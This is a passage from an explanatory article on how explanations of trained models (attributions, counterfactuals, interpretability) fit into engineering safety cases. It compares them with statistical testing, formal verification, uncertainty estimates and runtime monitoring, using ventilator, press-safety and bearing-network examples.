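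Another possibility is to explain a complex network so completely that nothing important is left out. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this for its language models, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about studying networks in detail and believes researchers can now understand most neurons. A bearing network may be easier to explain because it is far smaller than a language model, but a certification rule shouldn't assume that a complete explanation is available.

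### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which quotes this definition, dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and narrower claims branching below it. Each branch should end in evidence. An assessor can therefore ask which claim an explanation supports, instead of whether the model is "explainable".

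Jia and colleagues drew such a tree for their ventilator model. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient, so the top claim is that the model meets its requirement for timely predictions. The claims below it cover the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the final checks. Explanations support three parts of the tree.

The team used one kind of explanation to decide which patients to train on, estimating how much each training record had influenced a wrong prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed their breathing tube put back in, so the team removed all such patients from the training data. The team also computed attributions to check whether the model relied on sensible medical factors. The highest-ranked inputs, such as sedation level and oxygen setting, matched a checklist that clinicians already use.

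Jia and colleagues looked for counterfactuals, altered patient records that reverse the model's prediction, as evidence of robustness. For one patient, the smallest change they found involved five inputs, but they note that one patient is not enough. Finding such a record also proves only that five changes are enough to reverse the prediction, not that four would be too few. A claim of robustness needs proof that no smaller change would reverse the prediction, which a search for examples cannot provide.

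Jia and colleagues give explanations no role in technical validation, which checks whether the software is built correctly and produces repeatable results. They conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and say that clinical trials would often be needed before use. An engineering product would likewise often need rig tests or flight tests.

The value of an explanation in a safety case depends heavily on whether it reveals a flaw. If attributions point to one, such as a hand detector's reliance on blue gloves, testers can confirm it directly and no longer need to trust the attributions. But when nothing looks suspicious, the assessor needs to know how often attributions would reveal a flaw if there were one.

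Suppose one detector in ten relies on a shortcut, and a review of its attributions never raises a false alarm. If the review catches 80% of shortcuts, a clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 2.2%. If it catches only 30%, the probability falls to 7.2%, which is too little to justify the effort. Developers can estimate the catch rate by planting various shortcuts in copies of the detector and giving the attributions to reviewers who don't know which copies are faulty. The estimate will be too high if real shortcuts are subtler than planted ones.

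Assessors should also compare an explanation with what the same method produces for a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that explanation methods can produce plausible results for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard analysis appeared to find a response to human emotions in a dead salmon. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. For example, if 45% of a bearing network's attribution falls on the fault frequencies, the maker could compute the same score for 100 untrained networks. If 20 of those also reached 45%, the score would be weak evidence.

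### How other evidence compares

The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed expected explanations to matter less for certification than formal verification, uncertainty estimates and the examination of AI by other AI systems. Explanations are used to answer different questions from these methods and statistical testing, so they can add to the other methods but not replace them.

| Evidence | What it can establish that an explanation cannot | What an explanation can add |
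|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | An upper limit on the error rate in the tested conditions, with a stated confidence | A possible cause of errors, and conditions missing from the tests |
| Formal verification | That no input in a defined region breaks a defined rule | Ideas for which rules to check |
| Uncertainty estimates | How often the true value falls within a stated range | What the badly predicted cases have in common |
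| Runtime monitoring | Detection of defined problems in service, in time to act | Signs that the model and its monitor share a weakness |

Testers can evaluate a model statistically without knowing how it works, but they have to choose representative cases. One expert pointed out that conventional testing relies on the "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that a result for one case holds for a whole group of similar cases. If a press stops in time with a 100 kg tool and a 200 kg tool, engineers can usually assume that it will also stop in time with a 150 kg tool. For a network, nobody knows in advance which images belong to the same group. A faithful attribution can help testers define the groups, for example by showing that glove colour affects the network's output and should vary in the test set.

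Formal verification is a mathematical proof about a model. Suppose one unit of a network computes h = max(0, 2a − b) and the network's output is 3 − h. If a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the output between 1.9 and 2.5. If the network raises an alarm whenever its output is above 1.5, every input in that region triggers the alarm. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, which no number of tests or counterfactual searches could do.

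In a larger network, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer and may become too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by considering separately whether each unit is on or off, but 50 undecided units could require up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Fresz and colleagues therefore write that verification often struggles with real applications, while Jia and colleagues cite a survey of tools that can handle millions of neurons. Both statements can be true, because faster methods use approximations and may fail to prove a rule that the network obeys.

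A proof also needs a rule that can be written as mathematics, such as "No change in brightness of up to 2% makes the detector lose this hand". Engineers cannot write "detect every hand" this way because no formula covers all images of hands. A proof of the brightness rule would not reveal that the detector depends on blue gloves. Once engineers have used attributions to find that dependence, they can write a rule about colour and try to prove that too.

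Engineers can check an uncertainty estimate against results, as with the helicopter weight estimator's 90% ranges, but the overall success rate can hide a group of bad predictions. The ranges might contain the true weight on 855 of 900 ordinary flights but only 45 of 100 flights with a load slung underneath, which is still 90% overall. If attributions for the missed flights all pointed to unusual engine torque, an engineer could then test slung loads separately.

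A runtime monitor works while the machine is running, as EASA's monitoring objectives require, and can trigger a safe response. An explanation can't do that unless someone or something acts on it in time. Monitors often provide much of the safety of a system with a trained model, but only if the monitor and the model don't fail together. Suppose a press's detector misses one hand in 10,000 and a separate monitor fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a hand gets past both once in a million entries. If half of the detector's misses happen in dim light, and the monitor never works in dim light, the rate is about once in 20,000 entries. Attributions might show beforehand that both systems rely on the contrast between skin and metal, and the maker could then measure how often they fail together in dim light.
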